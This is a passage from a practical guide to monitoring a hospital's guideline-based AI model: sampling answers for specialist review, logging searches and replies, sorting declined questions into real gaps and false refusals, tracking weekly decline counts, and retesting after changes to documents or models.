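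Rejection is also a poor measure of error. In cardiology, doctors rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40, though some of their questions were similar. The doctors who explained their ratings complained of false statements and missing details. They may have caught errors that the nurse practitioners missed, or they may have needed more detail for their work. Either way, a system that declined when it predicted rejection could refuse a doctor's question and answer the same question from a nurse practitioner.

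A more basic problem for an assistant that answers from guidelines is that the predictor, like a scope classifier, doesn't use the documents. A hospital could use the predictor to choose conversations for specialists to review, but the assistant should still decide whether to decline based on the retrieved text.

### Reviewing a random sample

A hospital also needs to review randomly chosen conversations, because even a good predictor learns only from the people who leave ratings. In Brussels, staff held about 3,000 conversations a month. If staff rated 1.6% of them, as in the American study, the team would have about 48 ratings a month, mostly from people with strong opinions.

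Suppose specialists instead review 100 random answers each month, and 2% of all answers are wrong. They will find two errors in an average month, but there is a 13% chance that they find none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Over three months and 300 answers, the chance of finding none falls below 1%. A month with no errors found is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate, and the team should combine results from several months.

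A random sample may contain few of the most dangerous questions. If one conversation in 50 is about a dose, a sample of 100 will include about two. The team should therefore draw a separate sample of answers about doses, or have a pharmacist read all of them in the first weeks. Reviewers should check each answer against the hospital's documents, not against general medical knowledge.

### What to record

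The team can investigate an answer only if the software has recorded how it produced that answer. Waldock and colleagues recommend recording the time, the source documents and the user's reasons for overriding a recommendation, but an assistant that should decline when its documents hold no answer needs to record more than that.

| Record | What it helps the team find out |
|---|---|
| The question as typed, and any rewritten version used for the search | Whether rewriting changed its meaning |
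| The user's role and department | Whether one group gets worse answers |
| Every search, with the chunks returned and their scores | Whether the search missed an existing answer |
| The version of each document, the instructions and the models | Which change caused a new error |
| The result of each check, and any draft it blocked | Whether a check is too strict or too lenient |
| The status word and the full reply | What the user actually saw |
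| Links opened, follow-up questions and ratings | Whether the user checked the source or tried again |

If a nurse rewords a declined question and then gets an answer, the first reply may have been a false refusal. But the new wording may also have led the assistant to give an answer that the documents don't support. A reviewer should read both replies, because simply counting answered second attempts as successes would include those unsupported answers.

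These records can contain patient details even when the assistant has no access to patient files. Wilhelmi and colleagues told users of their rheumatology chatbots not to enter personal data and did not collect names, but the software did not automatically remove identifying details from what people typed. It also did not delete conversations automatically during the study. A hospital should decide before launch who may read the conversations and when the software deletes them. The hospital can keep the counts for longer, along with useful questions from which identifying details have been removed.

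### Turning declined questions into repairs

Someone should review the declined questions every week to find out why the assistant declined each one. In the hypothetical week below, the assistant received 600 questions and declined 78.

| Reason | Declines | Who acts | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document contains the answer | 31 | Document owner | Write the missing guidance, or state the gap |
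| A document contains it, but the search missed it | 22 | Technical team | Repair the scan, chunk, label or search |
| The model received it and declined, or a check blocked the answer | 9 | Technical team | Adjust the instructions or the check, then retest |
| The question is outside the assistant's purpose | 16 | Technical team | Explain more clearly what the assistant is for |

The second and third rows are false refusals, 31 in all. They need no new guidance, so sending them to document owners would waste the owners' time and leave the fault unfixed. The owners should receive only the 31 real gaps, grouped by topic, with the number of people who asked. A gap that could lead to a wrong dose should come first, even if only one person asked about it.

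If the kidney unit already has a protocol on paper, the owner of the gentamicin guideline can arrange for it to be added. If no protocol exists, specialists can write one. They may instead decide that dosing on dialysis is too individual for a general rule, in which case the owner can add a short note that names the kidney team. The team should record the decision and tell the people who asked, so they don't conclude that reporting gaps is pointless.

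Filling one gap often creates new near-scope questions. Suppose the kidney unit adds a gentamicin protocol for haemodialysis. A doctor may then ask about peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the patient's abdomen as the filter instead of a machine. The new protocol resembles that question more closely than the old dosing table did. The team should move the haemodialysis question to the answerable part of the test set and add the peritoneal dialysis question to the unanswerable part.

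The weekly number of declines can also reveal a fault that nobody has reported. If the assistant normally declines a share p of n questions, the number in an ordinary week should usually lie within

n × p ± 1.96 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 600 questions a week and a usual decline rate of 13%, the expected number of declines is 78, with a normal range of 62 to 94. A week with 120 declines may mean that a group of documents has dropped out of the index. A week with 40 is just as important to investigate, because the documents may have improved, but a model update may also have made the assistant more likely to guess. Questions vary with the season and the arrival of new staff, so a number outside the range is a reason to check the records but doesn't prove there is a fault.

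### Retesting after every change

A change to any part of the system can affect when it declines to answer. The team doesn't need to repeat every test after each change, but it should know which tests are needed.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new, revised or withdrawn document | Questions on that topic, near-scope questions around it, and whether the old version still turns up |
| The chunking method or the embedding model | How often the search finds the right chunk, any minimum search score, and then the full test set |
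| The language model or its instructions | The full test set, with answerable and unanswerable questions |
| A check or its threshold | The full test set with all other checks switched on |

The Belgian hospital's tests show why the last row matters. The developer tested three additions to the system on 163 questions. One searched again when the first results were poor, another removed irrelevant sentences from the retrieved text, and the third added safety checks. Without any of them, the system passed 95.7% of the questions. Each addition on its own raised this to between 98.2% and 99.4%, but with all three the system passed only 96.3%. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but they show that a team can't assume separate improvements will add up.

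The overall pass rate also doesn't show which results changed. The combined version passed five questions that the original system had failed, but failed four that the original had passed, a net gain of one. If one of those four had been the dialysis question, the new version would have been more dangerous despite its better score. After each change, the team should list every question whose result has changed, and a specialist should read the new failures before staff can use the new version.

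A hospital that uses an outside company's model also needs to know when that model changes. The contract should let the hospital stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. As a safeguard, software can run the same 50 or so test questions through the assistant every night, including some it should decline, and alert the team if the status word for any question changes. Because a model's replies can vary between attempts, the team should repeat that question a few times before looking for a cause.

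### When a wrong answer reaches staff

If a pharmacist finds that a conversion error has shifted one column of a dosing table and the assistant has been quoting the wrong doses, correcting the table is not enough, because some doctors may already have acted on those doses. With a full record, the team can find every reply that cited the chunk containing the table and contact the people who received those replies so they can check on their patients. If the software has saved only the final text of each reply, the team has to search for the wrong number and may miss replies that worded it differently.

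The team also needs a way to stop the errors at once, whether by removing a single document, blocking answers on one topic or switching the assistant off. Someone on every shift should know whom to call. If the team blocks only dose questions, staff can keep using the assistant for other policies, but its reply to a dose question should state that the team has suspended those answers. Otherwise a doctor might conclude that the hospital has no guideline. Before lifting the block, the team should add the question that exposed the error to its test set, along with questions about the other rows of the table.
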